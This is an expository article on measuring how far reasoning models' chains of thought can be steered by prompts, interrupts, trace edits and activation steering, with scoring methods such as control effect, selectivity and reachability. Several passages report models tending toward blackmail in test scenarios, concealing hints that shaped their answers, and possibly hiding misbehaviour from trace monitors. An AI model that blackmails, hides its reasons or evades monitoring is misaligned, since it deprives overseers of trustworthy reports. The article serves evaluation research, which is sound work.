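# Measuring how well a reasoning model's thinking can be steered from outside

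## Reasoning traces and the points where an operator can intervene

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it gives a final answer. Examples include OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. The intermediate text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and a run is one pass from the prompt to the final answer. Since the answer comes after the trace and depends on it, an operator (a developer, a user, or a program working for one of them) can try to change the answer, or how the model reaches it, by interfering with the trace. A user may notice a wrong premise halfway through a long computation, a developer may want shorter traces because every word costs money, and an overseer may want to turn a plan away from something dangerous without stopping the whole job. Most experiments that test how well such interventions work date from 2025 and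 2026.

A reasoning model is defined partly by its training, because an ordinary chat model also writes steps if a user asks for them. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) reserves the term for models that learned to write long traces through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful runs, or from the output of such models. The difference matters for control. In BIG-Bench Mistake, a test where a model must find the first wrong step in a piece of reasoning, GPT-4 located 44.0% of the errors in multistep arithmetic and the reasoning model QwQ-32B located 90.3%. Training for reasoning does not explain all of that gap, since the reasoning and non-reasoning versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B scored almost the same on arithmetic (76.4% and 76.0%), though they scored 50.8% and 2.8% on word sorting.

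### How a trace grows

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) writes the process as two stages, with x for the prompt, r for the trace and y for the answer:

rᵢ = LM(x, r₁ … rᵢ₋₁), then yⱼ = LM(x, r, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁)

Each token in the trace or the answer depends on the prompt and every token before it, so each answer token depends on the whole trace. This holds even if the model did not write the earlier tokens itself.

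Suppose a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, and she eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest at $2 each. Asked what she earns in a day, a model may write 3 + 4 = 7, then 16 − 7 = 9, then 9 × 2 = 18, and answer $18. If somebody inserts the line 3 + 4 = 6 at the start of the trace and the model continues without correcting it, the model will write 16 − 6 = 10 and 10 × 2 = 20. Both later steps are correct arithmetic, so the error in the total comes entirely from the inserted line.

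A model's own mistakes spread in the same way. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) describes a trace that gave 29 as the remainder of 1024 divided by 33 (it is 1), then gave three more wrong remainders and used them in later products. Replacing only the final number would have left the derivation wrong. A correction has to arrive before later steps reuse the bad value, so the timing of an intervention matters as well as its content.

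*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) gives a structural reason why the trace matters so much. One pass through the network has a fixed number of layers and so a fixed depth of computation, but a hard problem may need any number of steps, each depending on the result of the last. The model can continue for as long as the problem requires by writing down partial results and reading them back in.

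### Four places to intervene

The easiest intervention is an instruction in the prompt, such as "add up the eggs she keeps before you subtract". Anyone who can type to the model can do this. But the instruction comes before the trace, so it has to keep influencing the model over what may be thousands of tokens of the model's own text. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* reports that reasoning models can overlook constraints in the prompt. It also reports that attention, the mechanism that weights earlier tokens when the model computes the next one, falls mostly on the trace during reasoning and little on the prompt.

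An operator can also impose a limit or send a message during a run. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, distinguish three such interventions: a hard interrupt, which closes the trace and forces an answer; a soft interrupt, which asks the model to hurry; and an update, which changes the facts of the problem. In a word problem that counts eggs and then asks for money, a hard interrupt after the step 16 − 7 = 9 might well produce the answer 9, which is the number of eggs. *Drop the Act* (2026) records a real case, in a word problem about how far outside a dragon's reach a javelin thrower can stand. When stopped at the first step, the model answers 1200 feet, which is the range of the throw; the right answer is 200. This kind of intervention requires software that can halt generation at a chosen token and resume from the partial trace with something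 added. The commercial interfaces that Wu and colleagues considered did not offer this.

Writing into the trace itself requires more access, because the operator must be able to read the raw trace and have the model continue from an edited copy. Models treat the same words differently when they appear there. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) took a hint to leave Lincoln off a list and placed it in several positions. The models treated the hint as something the user wanted when it was in the user's prompt, but expressed it in the first person, as "I should avoid Lincoln", when it was inside the trace.

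A larger experiment points to the same conclusion as that case study. In *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, Li, Shi and Li (2026) gave models a stored trace whose conclusion the current evidence contradicted. When gpt-oss-20b continued from that trace as its own thinking, it followed the evidence in 24.0% of conflicts on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require two documents. When it received the same trace as user text in a separate request, it followed the evidence in 78.0% of conflicts. However, the separate request also put the evidence last, and Li and colleagues attribute most of the gap to that ordering in two of their three models.

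The fourth place lies beneath the text. As the network processes a token, every layer computes a long list of numbers, the activations, which the next layer takes as its input and from which the final layer derives the next token. An operator who holds the model's weights and runs the code can change these numbers and leave the words alone. One method adds a steering vector:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation at some layer, v is a direction associated with a behaviour, and α is the steering strength. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) computed such a v by averaging activations over runs in which the model recovered from a planted error, then subtracting the average over normal runs. Adding v to the activations made models better at finding mistakes.

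Another method copies activations from one point to another. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) reports that for almost every problem it tried, at least one such copy produced the right answer, even where the written trace had led to a wrong one. This is a lenient criterion, since there are many places to try. However, only 20.7% of the successful copies still worked when the experimenters replaced the activations with random numbers of the same overall size.

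### Why a single run proves little

The network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. The same prompt can therefore lead to different traces and different answers. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue that a reasoning model defines a distribution over traces, and that one sample is not enough to show what caused an answer. When they asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview a job candidate, it answered yes in an average of 46.3% of runs across eight prompts they had selected because the outcomes varied.

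If an outcome occurs in about half of runs, two runs of an unchanged prompt will disagree about half the time. Comparing one run with an intervention to one run without it would therefore show an "effect" in about half of trials, even if the intervention did nothing. To avoid this, researchers sample many runs. von Recum and colleagues sampled eight continuations from every edited trace and counted a model as robust on a problem if at least five reached the right answer. Macar and colleagues sampled 100 continuations from each sentence of the traces in their main experiment.

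Macar and colleagues also used resampling to check whether inserted text is something the model would write. They call an intervention on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced the new text from the preceding text, and off-policy if not. Even a line that the same model wrote in another context counts as off-policy. To obtain on-policy text, they sampled many continuations at the chosen point and kept those with the intended meaning, such as doubt or an ethical concern.

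In scenarios where models tended towards blackmail or whistleblowing, inserting off-policy sentences (handwritten or borrowed) barely changed how often they did either. Resampled sentences had a much larger effect, in some cases eliminating the behaviour. The difference was smaller in the text right around the insertion, where 67.4% of resampled sentences shifted the plan in the blackmail scenario, compared with 62.0% to 64.7% for the various off-policy types.

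An experiment that inserts handwritten lines into the trace may understate how much the trace matters, because it partly measures how the model responds to text it would be unlikely to write. The remedy is to use lines the model is likely to write itself. This is of limited use to an operator who wants to correct a mistake, because the operator would not need to intervene if the model were likely to write the correction.

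### Properties easily mistaken for control

A model that solves more problems is not necessarily easier to steer or harder to derail. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) tested recoverability, which is how often a model still reaches the right answer after misleading text enters its trace. AM-Thinking-32B had the highest average of their 15 models on mathematics benchmarks, 82.6%, but recovered only 33.4% of the time. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 59.9% and recovered 98.4% of the time. The recovery tests used only problems that every model had solved in all eight of its unaided attempts, so a lack of mathematical skill cannot explain the difference.

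Compliance in the final answer is also a poor guide to compliance in the trace. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* found that models follow instructions about their traces less well than instructions about their output. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied 5% of the time when told to reason about a genetics problem without the word "chromosome". Pressure can also change a model's answer without changing the conclusion in its trace. In an example from *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026), a user asks "Are you sure?" and Qwen3-32B works through a multiple-choice question again, reaches C in its trace, and then answers D.

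Faithfulness is how well a trace reflects what determined the answer. Macar and colleagues distinguish it from causal influence, because text in a trace can change what a model does without explaining the computation behind it. A model may also leave out the cause when asked for its reasons. Hao and colleagues inserted crude hints to omit an obvious item from a list, such as Einstein from the great scientists of the 20th century. The share of DeepSeek-R1's lists that contained the expected item fell from 99.7% to 26.4%. When they asked why the item was missing, the model acknowledged the hint in only 5.1% of cases.

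A model's control over its trace may be unwelcome when the trace is monitored (read for signs of misbehaviour), because the model could keep those signs out. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* therefore treats models' weak control as reassuring. But a trace can be untrustworthy even when control is low. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* points out that training which directly rewards or penalises the content of traces could make them unreliable for monitoring.

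### Easy to correct, easy to mislead

Suppose a model working on the duck problem mistakenly writes 3 + 4 = 6, and an operator inserts "No, 3 + 4 = 7". A model that accepts every inserted line will go on to answer $18, so the intervention succeeds. But if the trace correctly begins 3 + 4 = 7 and the operator inserts "No, 3 + 4 = 6", the same model will also accept that line and answer $20. It would get a perfect score in an experiment that inserted only corrections and the lowest possible score in one that inserted only errors. A model that ignored every insertion would get the opposite scores, which would be just as misleading. Good control means accepting corrections and rejecting errors, so a measurement has to test both.

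*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) measures how simulated peers influence a model's answers. It does not examine reasoning traces, and the four models it tests had no reasoning training. Each model answered a question, saw the answers of six peers and answered again. When all six gave the right answer, Qwen2.5-7B adopted it in 98.2% of the cases where its first answer was wrong. When all six gave the same wrong answer, it abandoned a right first answer in 95.5% of cases. The corresponding rates for Gemma-2-9B were much lower, at 5.0% and 18.4%. Averaged over the four models, unanimous wrong peers raised the rate of changes from right to wrong by 47.3 percentage points compared with a divided group, while unanimous right peers raised the rate of changes from wrong to right by 18.8 points. Some of that difference may arise because the questions a model first gets wrong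 are likely to be harder.

It can be unclear whether a reasoning model has accepted an inserted line. Phan and colleagues inserted the error 3 + 4 = 6 into a word problem whose right answer is $18. The trace of R1-32B, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, carried the error through to $20, but the model then answered $18. Across the R1 models they tested on such problems, 55% to 78% of runs combined a wrong trace with a right answer, and fewer than 6% openly corrected the error. These models are therefore easy to mislead if judged by their traces, even though their answers mostly stay right.

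A model can check 3 + 4 for itself, but not "she eats 5 eggs today, not 3", which only the operator knows. The updates that Wu and colleagues sent mid-run were often of this second kind, changing given values that the model needed to reach the right answer. About 80% of the errors that followed came from what they call self-doubt, a failure to validate the new information and use it. A model that distrusts "she eats 5" as it should distrust "3 + 4 = 6" will get the day's earnings wrong.

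## How a control score is defined and calculated

Whether an experiment inserts corrections, errors or both, it needs a way to turn many runs into a number. The usual starting point is a difference between two rates. An experimenter picks a target, meaning an outcome that somebody can check in a finished run, such as "the answer is $18" or "the trace has fewer than 500 tokens". The experimenter then samples many runs with the intervention and many under a baseline condition without it, and a scorer decides for each run whether the target occurred. The control effect is

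control effect = P(target | intervention) − P(target | baseline)

where the share of runs that hit the target serves as the estimate of each probability. Take some invented figures for the duck problem. A model whose trace already contains the error 3 + 4 = 6 answers $18 in 40 of 100 runs. When an operator adds "No, 3 + 4 = 7", it answers $18 in 85 of 100. The control effect is 45 percentage points. If the model had answered $18 in 95 of 100 runs without any help, the same correction could have added 5 points at most, so a small effect may only mean that there was little left to gain.

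Work on activations uses the same form of score. *Curveball Steering* (2026) measures the change in the probability that a model picks the answer option matching a behaviour such as power-seeking. But an average change can hide effects in opposite directions. If an intervention raises the target rate by 20 points on 70% of prompts and lowers it by 10 points on the rest, the average change is +11 points. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) therefore also reports the fraction of samples that steering moves in the wrong direction.

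When an intervention has an adjustable strength, as a steering vector does, some researchers vary the strength and fit a straight line to the results. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) defines steerability as the slope of that line, so a model's existing tendency towards the behaviour does not in itself raise its score. The slope can't be calculated for an instruction or an inserted sentence, because neither has a strength that can be varied in this way.

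The scorer can be a rule or another language model. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, 2026) preferred rules such as a word count, because a learned scorer's mistakes can look like failures of control. Some targets can't be scored by a rule, such as whether a response expresses a given concept. For that, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (*Does Steering Break Your Model?*, 2026) had GPT-4o-mini grade each response 0, 1 or 2.

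### Choosing the baseline

"Without the intervention" sounds like one condition, but experimenters have several to choose from, and the choice can decide the result.

The simplest baseline is to run the model again with nothing added. This matters most when the experimenter has sorted problems by the model's first answer. A problem that the model solves in 70% of runs may be classed as correct after one success, and 30% of later runs will fail even with no intervention. Without the baseline, those failures would be counted as correct answers abandoned because of the intervention. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model was told that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was. The model abandoned 22–32% of its correct answers and repaired only about 6% of its wrong ones. The paper compares both rates with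 a fresh sample given no feedback.

von Recum and colleagues had a related problem to solve. They inserted disruptions into traces for problems that all nine of their models had answered correctly, so that later errors would come from the disruption alone. This removes most of the difficulty, though a problem that a model solves in 80% of runs could still pass such a filter, and some of its later failures would be ordinary bad luck.

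A placebo is a stricter baseline, because an arbitrary change to a model's activations may alter its behaviour just by disturbing it. To check for this, Yang and colleagues shuffled the examples at random so that the resulting vector would no longer carry the concept, then built the vector in the usual way, as the difference between two averages.

The control effect can also be measured against the best prompt alone. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a behaviour occurs in 20% of runs with no intervention, 55% with a good instruction in the prompt, and 60% with a steering vector. The vector's control effect is 40 points against the untouched model and 5 points against the prompt. Readers can use the first figure to judge whether the vector does anything, and the second to judge whether it is worth the trouble of getting access to the model's activations.

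Prompting is a hard baseline to beat. Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods on two sizes of Gemma-2, neither of them a reasoning model. On both sizes, any activation method that expressed the target concept more strongly than prompting also caused more damage elsewhere. For their main prompting baseline, a language model wrote a short context for each concept. They also tested a fixed template. The "best prompt" is only the best one that somebody tried, so a careless search for prompts will make the methods compared against it look better than they should.

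### Success over several runs

An experimenter can report only the rate per run, but von Recum and colleagues also score whether a model is robust on each problem. They count how many of their N = 8 continuations reach the right answer and call this number K. The model is robust at least once if K ≥ 1, by majority if K ≥ 5, and in all runs if K = 8.

Suppose each run has an independent 70% chance of success. The chance that all eight fail is 0.3⁸, or about 0.007%, so the model passes the first criterion about 99.99% of the time. The chance that all eight succeed is 0.7⁸, about 6%. For the majority, one adds up the chances of exactly 5, 6, 7 and 8 successes:

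P(K ≥ 5) = Σ C(8, k) · 0.7ᵏ · 0.3⁸⁻ᵏ, for k = 5 to 8, which is about 81%

C(8, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 8 runs succeed. So the same model can be rated nearly perfect, fairly good or hopeless on the same problem.

| Chance of success per run | At least once in 8 | Majority (5 or more) | All 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% | 36% | 0.4% |
| 70% | 99.99% | 81% | 6% |
| 90% | over 99.99% | 99.5% | 43% |

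The majority criterion also enlarges differences in the middle of the range. An increase in the per-run rate from 50% to 70% raises the majority score by 45 points, while an increase from 70% to 90% raises it by about 19.

These figures assume a single problem with a fixed chance of success. If a model always solves 70% of the problems in a test and never solves the others, all three criteria give 70%. A wide gap between the criteria therefore indicates that results on the same problem vary between runs, while a narrow gap indicates that the model consistently solves some problems and consistently fails others. The preferred criterion depends on the use. An operator who can check answers and rerun the model needs only one success, while a system that acts on every run without supervision must succeed every time.

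### Selectivity

A control effect covers only one kind of intervention at a time, but good control means both accepting corrections and rejecting errors. Selectivity accounts for both by taking the rate at which a model takes up correct interventions minus the rate at which it takes up wrong ones.

In an invented example, model A follows 60% of correct corrections and 25% of wrong ones, while model B follows 90% and 80%. An experiment that used only correct corrections would score B 30 points higher. But A's selectivity, the difference between its two rates, is 35 points and B's is only 10, because B follows wrong corrections almost as often as correct ones.

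The measure has a source in work on sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users who are wrong. Sinha, in *SycoBench-600*, introduced "correction selectivity" in 2026 for multiple-choice questions. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Wavering Oracles*, wrote it as

S = U − F

U is the share of initially wrong answers that become correct after the user proposes the right option. F is the share of initially correct answers that become wrong after the user proposes a wrong option. Neither work examines reasoning traces. Nee and colleagues switched reasoning off where the model offered it in the three models they ran themselves, and allowed at most four tokens of output. Selectivity is applied to interventions in a trace here as a way to compare experiments, and most of the experimenters whose rates are used to calculate it did not calculate it themselves.

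Nee and colleagues' results for ten models show that subtracting one rate from the other can hide large differences in behavior. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku have almost the same selectivity, 54.3 and 52.2 points. Gemini accepted 59.0% of right suggestions and gave up 4.7% of its correct answers when given a wrong one. Claude accepted 99.8% of right suggestions and gave up 47.6% of its correct answers. SmolLM3-3B adopted every suggestion, right or wrong, so its selectivity was zero. A model that ignored every suggestion would also score zero.

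Selectivity can also be negative. Gemma3-4B abandoned 49.9% of its correct answers and repaired 35.8% of its wrong ones, for a selectivity of −14.1 points. This is partly because F counts every departure from the right answer, not only switches to the user's wrong option. A model that replied at random to a question with four options would be wrong 75% of the time and right 25%, for a selectivity of −50 points. Gemma's decisions were also erratic across wordings. When the user proposed the right option in three different wordings, Gemma either revised its answer all three times or kept it all three times on only 7.8% of questions.

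As in the experiment with simulated peers, the two rates come from different questions. Gemini was wrong at first in only 78 of 1,665 trials, so its rate of accepting corrections is uncertain. Similarly, recoverability is measured on problems the model can solve, while guidability, its counterpart for helpful text in a trace, is measured on problems the model normally fails.

The content of the intervention affects what the score measures. In Nee and colleagues' experiment, the user names an option, right or wrong, and gives no reason. A model can then accept right suggestions and reject wrong ones only if it recognises the right answer when it sees it, so the score partly measures knowledge. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) separates the two cases more clearly by having the user push back without new information when the model's first answer is right and supply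 relevant evidence when it is wrong. A model should keep its answer in the first case and change it in the second, even if it could not have found the right answer alone. This design seems better for mid-run updates such as "she eats 5 eggs today".

Finally, plain subtraction gives both kinds of intervention equal weight, but most operators are probably right more often than wrong. If 90% of interventions are correct, model B does the right thing in 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 20% = 83% of cases and model A in 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 75% = 61.5%. B does better as long as more than about 65% of interventions are correct and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. A is better for an operator who is often wrong, or who works where other people can insert text. This calculation requires the two component rates, not just the selectivity score.

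### Why side effects need their own figures

A side effect is a change the operator did not ask for. For a reasoning model, the most important side effects are lost accuracy and added tokens. Yang and colleagues calculate a side effect as the unsteered model's score minus the steered model's score on the same prompts, so a positive number means damage. They measure side effects on general knowledge, mathematics, language quality, refusal, social bias and several other properties. In most of their methods, a stronger intervention produced more of the target concept but also more damage. Comparing methods at a single strength can therefore favour different methods depending on the strength chosen, so Yang and colleagues plot the whole curve across strengths.

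Success criteria based only on correct answers don't count tokens, so a disruption that makes the trace much longer can look nearly harmless. When von Recum and colleagues inserted noise or false statements, models mostly recovered, but in some settings their traces grew to more than three times the original length. Rewording the trace without changing its meaning made it shorter and reduced accuracy.

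If selectivity, lost accuracy and added tokens are combined into one score, the ranking of models can depend on the weight given to tokens. Suppose that under intervention model A, with a selectivity of 35, also loses 4 points of accuracy and writes 80% more tokens, while model B, with a selectivity of 10, loses 1 point and writes 10% more. If the score is selectivity minus lost accuracy, minus a quarter of a point for each per cent of added tokens, A gets 35 − 4 − 20 = 11 and B gets 10 − 1 − 2.5 = 6.5. If the token penalty is half a point instead, A gets −9 and B gets 4, so B ranks higher. No single weight suits every user, because extra tokens matter more to someone who runs a model a million times than to someone who runs it once.

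Published combined scores have the same difficulty in less obvious forms. Yang and colleagues use one to choose the strength of each method, following an earlier benchmark called AxBench. It is the harmonic mean of three grades from 0 to 2, for expression of the concept (C), relevance to the instruction (I) and fluency (F):

Overall = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F), or 0 if any grade is 0

A low grade lowers the harmonic mean more than it would lower an ordinary average, which stops a method from winning with fluent text that never mentions the concept. But grades of 2, 1, 2 and grades of 1, 2, 2 both give 1.5, even though the first response expresses the concept fully but hardly addresses the question, while the second addresses the question but expresses the concept only in part. The score does not include mathematics or safety, so Yang and colleagues measure them separately.

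*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) counts a response as a success only if it shows the intended behaviour and is coherent, and defines steerability as the share of responses that succeed. A score of 60% could therefore mean that the behaviour appeared in 60% of responses, all of them coherent, or that it appeared in every response but 40% were incoherent.

### Distance from a goal with several properties

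Chang and colleagues' framework, published at the AAAI conference in 2026, handles side effects by geometry. They represent a text as a point whose coordinates are measurable properties, each scaled from 0 to 1. In their experiments the properties were reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. A request to rewrite a text then involves three points: the source text z₀, the goal z\*, and the model's output ẑ. Steering error is the straight-line distance between output and goal:

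steering error = ‖ẑ − z\*‖

A large error might mean that the model went too far or not far enough in the direction the user asked for, or that it changed something else. To separate these, Chang and colleagues split the gap z\* − ẑ into a part parallel to the requested movement z\* − z₀ and a part at right angles to it:

miscalibration = (length of the parallel part) / ‖z\* − z₀‖

orthogonality = (length of the right-angled part) / ‖ẑ − z₀‖

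Miscalibration is the overshoot or undershoot divided by the size of the requested change. Orthogonality is the unrequested change divided by the total change the model made, so a value of 0.7 means the unrequested change is 70% as large as the total. Keeping to a length limit is the special case in which only one property is measured, so a model can overshoot or undershoot but there is no other property for it to change.

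An invented example uses only reading difficulty and formality, in that order. The source text is at (0.2, 0.3), and the user wants it harder to read but no more formal, at (0.6, 0.3). The model's version lands at (0.5, 0.6), so it made most of the requested change in difficulty but also raised formality by 0.3, which the user didn't want. It misses the target by 0.1 in difficulty and 0.3 in formality, so the steering error is √(0.1² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.32. Miscalibration is the shortfall in difficulty divided by the requested change, or 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. The model moved the text a total distance of √(0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.42, of which 0.3 was in the unrequested direction, so orthogonality is 0.3/0.42 ≈ 0.71.

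For the preprint *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025), Chang and colleagues built a test of 64 source texts with 32 goals each, spread as evenly as possible so that rare requests (more formal but shorter) counted as much as common ones. Llama-3.3-70B had a median steering error of 0.452, against 0.770 for goals picked at random, and a median orthogonality of 0.718. Larger models were better calibrated, with median miscalibration falling from 0.667 in the 8B version of Llama 3.1 to 0.455 in the 70B version. Side effects hardly improved with size, and the preprint reports severe ones for every model in the study.

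Many of the side effects follow patterns in ordinary writing. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, also made a text more formal when asked to make it harder to read. Its steering error was 0.404 when it was asked to move difficulty and formality in the same direction and 0.535 when it was asked to move them in opposite directions.

Better prompts made little difference. Sampling several rewrites and keeping the one nearest the goal helped more. With four samples, the small Llama-3.1-8B did better than any model in the study did with a single attempt. Keeping the nearest rewrite applies the at-least-once criterion to distances, and it helped because the model could produce good rewrites but rarely did. Each doubling of the number of samples reduced the median error by at most 0.031.

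Chang and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B directly to reduce steering error, in a simpler test with two properties. Mean steering error fell from 0.300 to 0.119, but orthogonality, which measures side effects, barely changed (0.147 before, 0.160 after). When they rewarded only low orthogonality, it fell to 0.025, but miscalibration rose from 0.986 to 1.463. Before training, the model had copied the source text unchanged for 13.2% of prompts, which produces no side effects. A low orthogonality score therefore means little without also knowing how much of the request the model carried out.

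The framework was built for rewriting text. The models tested included reasoning models, but Chang and colleagues deleted the reasoning before scoring the rewrites. The formulas would work on reasoning traces if someone chose suitable properties, perhaps the length of a trace and the number of times the model checks a step. They would also need a substitute for z₀, because a rewriting task comes with a fixed source text and a trace does not. The natural substitute is a trace from a baseline run, but that differs from run to run, so an experimenter would have to use an average and allow for the spread around it.

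### Which outputs an operator can reach at all

These scores cover only interventions that someone has tried, so a poor score doesn't rule out a better intervention. In control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how inputs steer a system, engineers address this by considering the set of all outputs that the permitted inputs could produce.

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, brought this idea to language models. They take a fixed text x₀ and let an operator put up to k tokens of any kind in front of it. An output y is reachable if at least one such input makes the model continue with y. (Writing y into the text directly does not count.) The reachable set Rᵏ(x₀) contains every reachable output. A model is k-ε controllable on a dataset of pairs (x₀, y) if

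Pr[ y ∉ Rᵏ(x₀) ] ≤ ε

In words, at most a fraction ε of the desired outputs lie beyond the reach of a k-token input.

They tested this on Wikipedia passages, with the model outputting a single token chosen without randomness. With inputs of up to 10 tokens, they could make three models produce the passage's actual next word over 97% of the time. When the target was one of the 75 tokens with the highest probability under the model, they succeeded at least 85% of the time. When they drew targets uniformly at random from the whole vocabulary, they succeeded 46% of the time with Falcon-7b. Inputs of four tokens or fewer were enough to turn a few of the least likely tokens into the most likely ones.

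These percentages are lower bounds because Bhargava and colleagues looked for inputs with search algorithms, and a failed search does not prove that no suitable input exists. Falcon's vocabulary has about 65,000 tokens, which allows around 10⁴⁸ inputs of length 10. They also proved an upper bound for a single attention layer. If the fixed text pulls the layer's output too far from the desired one, no input of k tokens can compensate. The limit rises in proportion to k, so longer inputs can reach more outputs. The theorem covers one layer in isolation, and the gap between the lower and upper bounds for a whole model remains large.

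Reachability is also much weaker than control in the everyday sense. It requires only that a suitable input exists, even if that input is a meaningless string no operator would think of. Bhargava and colleagues left chain of thought and outputs longer than one token to later work. The 2026 review *When control meets large language models* still describes k-ε controllability as hard to estimate, because the system has so many possible states, with so little structure to guide a search.

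The problem is worse for a reasoning trace because the number of possible outputs multiplies with every token. The experimenter must also generate a whole trace, usually several times, to learn what one candidate input does.

Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, make the task manageable by asking for less. They drop exact outputs and measure a property of the output, such as its length or formality, which they divide into N bins. They also replace the search for a perfect input with random draws from a set of realistic ones, such as "write a story of formality 0.3". A bin counts as reachable from a starting text if the draws land in it with probability of at least p. To find all such bins with confidence 1 − δ, it is enough to take m samples, where

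m ≥ max( N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p) )

A single starting text may be unusually easy or hard, so they repeat this from k starting texts (here k counts texts, not tokens) and keep only the bins that all of them reached. The result estimates the α-controllable set, the bins that are reachable from at least a share 1 − α of starting texts. A second bound gives the number of texts needed to keep the error of the estimate below ε:

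k ≥ log(ε·δ) / log(1 − α)

Neither bound makes any assumption about how the model works inside.

Cheng and colleagues report coverage, the share of bins in the controllable set, separately from calibration, which is how closely the output matches the request. A model that wrote formal text whenever the user asked for informal text, and the reverse, could have full coverage but very poor calibration. In their test on formality, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B both reached full coverage after five turns of feedback with five examples in the prompt, but Qwen followed the requests more closely. Without examples, even Qwen's 14B version missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.33 for random outputs. Feedback did not reliably help either, and models told that a story was too informal often overcorrected and wrote too formally.

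The bounds also show how much sampling long traces require. Suppose an estimate uses 10 bins, ignores outcomes rarer than 5%, and counts only bins that at least 90% of starting texts can reach, with an error below 5% and overall confidence of about 90%. It then needs about 57 starting texts and 180 samples from each, or roughly 10,000 runs. This takes little compute for one-word answers, but with traces of 10,000 tokens it comes to 100 million tokens for one property of one model. Four properties with 10 bins each could produce as many as 10,000 combined bins, and since each starting text needs at least as many samples as there are bins, the total would rise to more than half a million runs. Cheng and colleagues note that properties usually vary together, which reduces the number of bins that matter, but they accept that the method scales badly for complicated outputs and suggest coarse bins,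 such as safe and unsafe. Their guarantee also applies only to the chosen inputs, starting texts and measure, so a new set of instructions or a different kind of problem requires a new estimate.

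## Instructions in the prompt about how to reason

Experimenters usually test an instruction about how to reason, such as "reason in capital letters only", by adding it to a prompt that contains a problem with a known answer. A program then splits the output at the markers between the reasoning trace and the answer, and scores the trace 1 if it follows the instruction and 0 if it doesn't. A second check scores whether the answer matches the known one. The compliance rate is the average of the first score over many prompts, and the accuracy is the average of the second.

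Following an instruction about how to reason and answering correctly need separate scores because a run can succeed at one and fail at the other. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which DeepSeek-R1 had to work out 10 + 5 and reason in fewer than five words. It correctly answered 15, but its trace opened with a twelve-word remark about the instruction and then continued.

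### Six instructions about form

Kwon and colleagues built 300 prompts of this kind. The questions come from five existing tests, which range from school arithmetic (GSM8K) to competition mathematics (AIME) and graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond). Each question carries one of six instructions:

| Instruction | Example | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Reason only in Chinese | 52 |
| Word limit | Reason in fewer than 80 words | 53 |
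| Disclaimer | End the reasoning with "THIS REASONING WAS PRODUCED BY AI" | 49 |
| JSON | Wrap the reasoning in JSON, a format that other programs can read | 47 |
| Capitals | Reason in English, in capital letters only | 43 |
| No commas | Reason without using any commas | 56 |

Simple text-matching rules check five of these, and a language-identification program checks the first. The six open-weight models were GPT-OSS-20B and 120B, DeepSeek-R1 and a 14B model distilled from it, GLM-4.5-Air, and Qwen3-235B. Kwon and colleagues left out closed models such as Claude because their interfaces did not return the traces the test needed.

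On average, the models followed the instructions in 15.6% of their reasoning traces. Qwen3-235B did best, at 25.0%. Misunderstanding the instructions can't explain such low figures, because the models complied far more often when Kwon and colleagues had them write out their reasoning in the answer and applied the same instructions there. Average compliance was then 57.3%, and Qwen3-235B reached 78.7%.

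The averages also combine very different results for different instructions. DeepSeek-R1 always reasoned in the requested language, but no model produced a compliant trace when told to reason in JSON or in capitals.

Some of the compliance would have occurred without any instruction. Every model scored over 27% on the language prompts, but 14 of those 52 prompts require English, so a model that always thought in English would score 26.9%. Kwon and colleagues also set the word limits at a length that a fifth of GPT-OSS-120B's traces meet anyway. If that model normally thinks in English, it could ignore every instruction and still comply on about 25 of the 300 prompts, or 8%. The published compliance rates don't subtract this baseline, so the instructions' actual effect must be smaller.

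Compliance was lower on harder problems. For each model, Kwon and colleagues correlated accuracy with compliance across the five source tests. All six correlations were positive, ranging from 0.387 for DeepSeek-R1 to 0.991 for GPT-OSS-20B and averaging 0.784. Trace length might have explained this, because it differs between tests and longer traces give a model more chances to break a rule. When Kwon and colleagues adjusted for length, the correlations stayed positive, but DeepSeek-R1's fell to 0.101 and Qwen3-235B's fell from 0.863 to 0.335. Each correlation is based on only five data points, so the agreement between models is more convincing than any single value.

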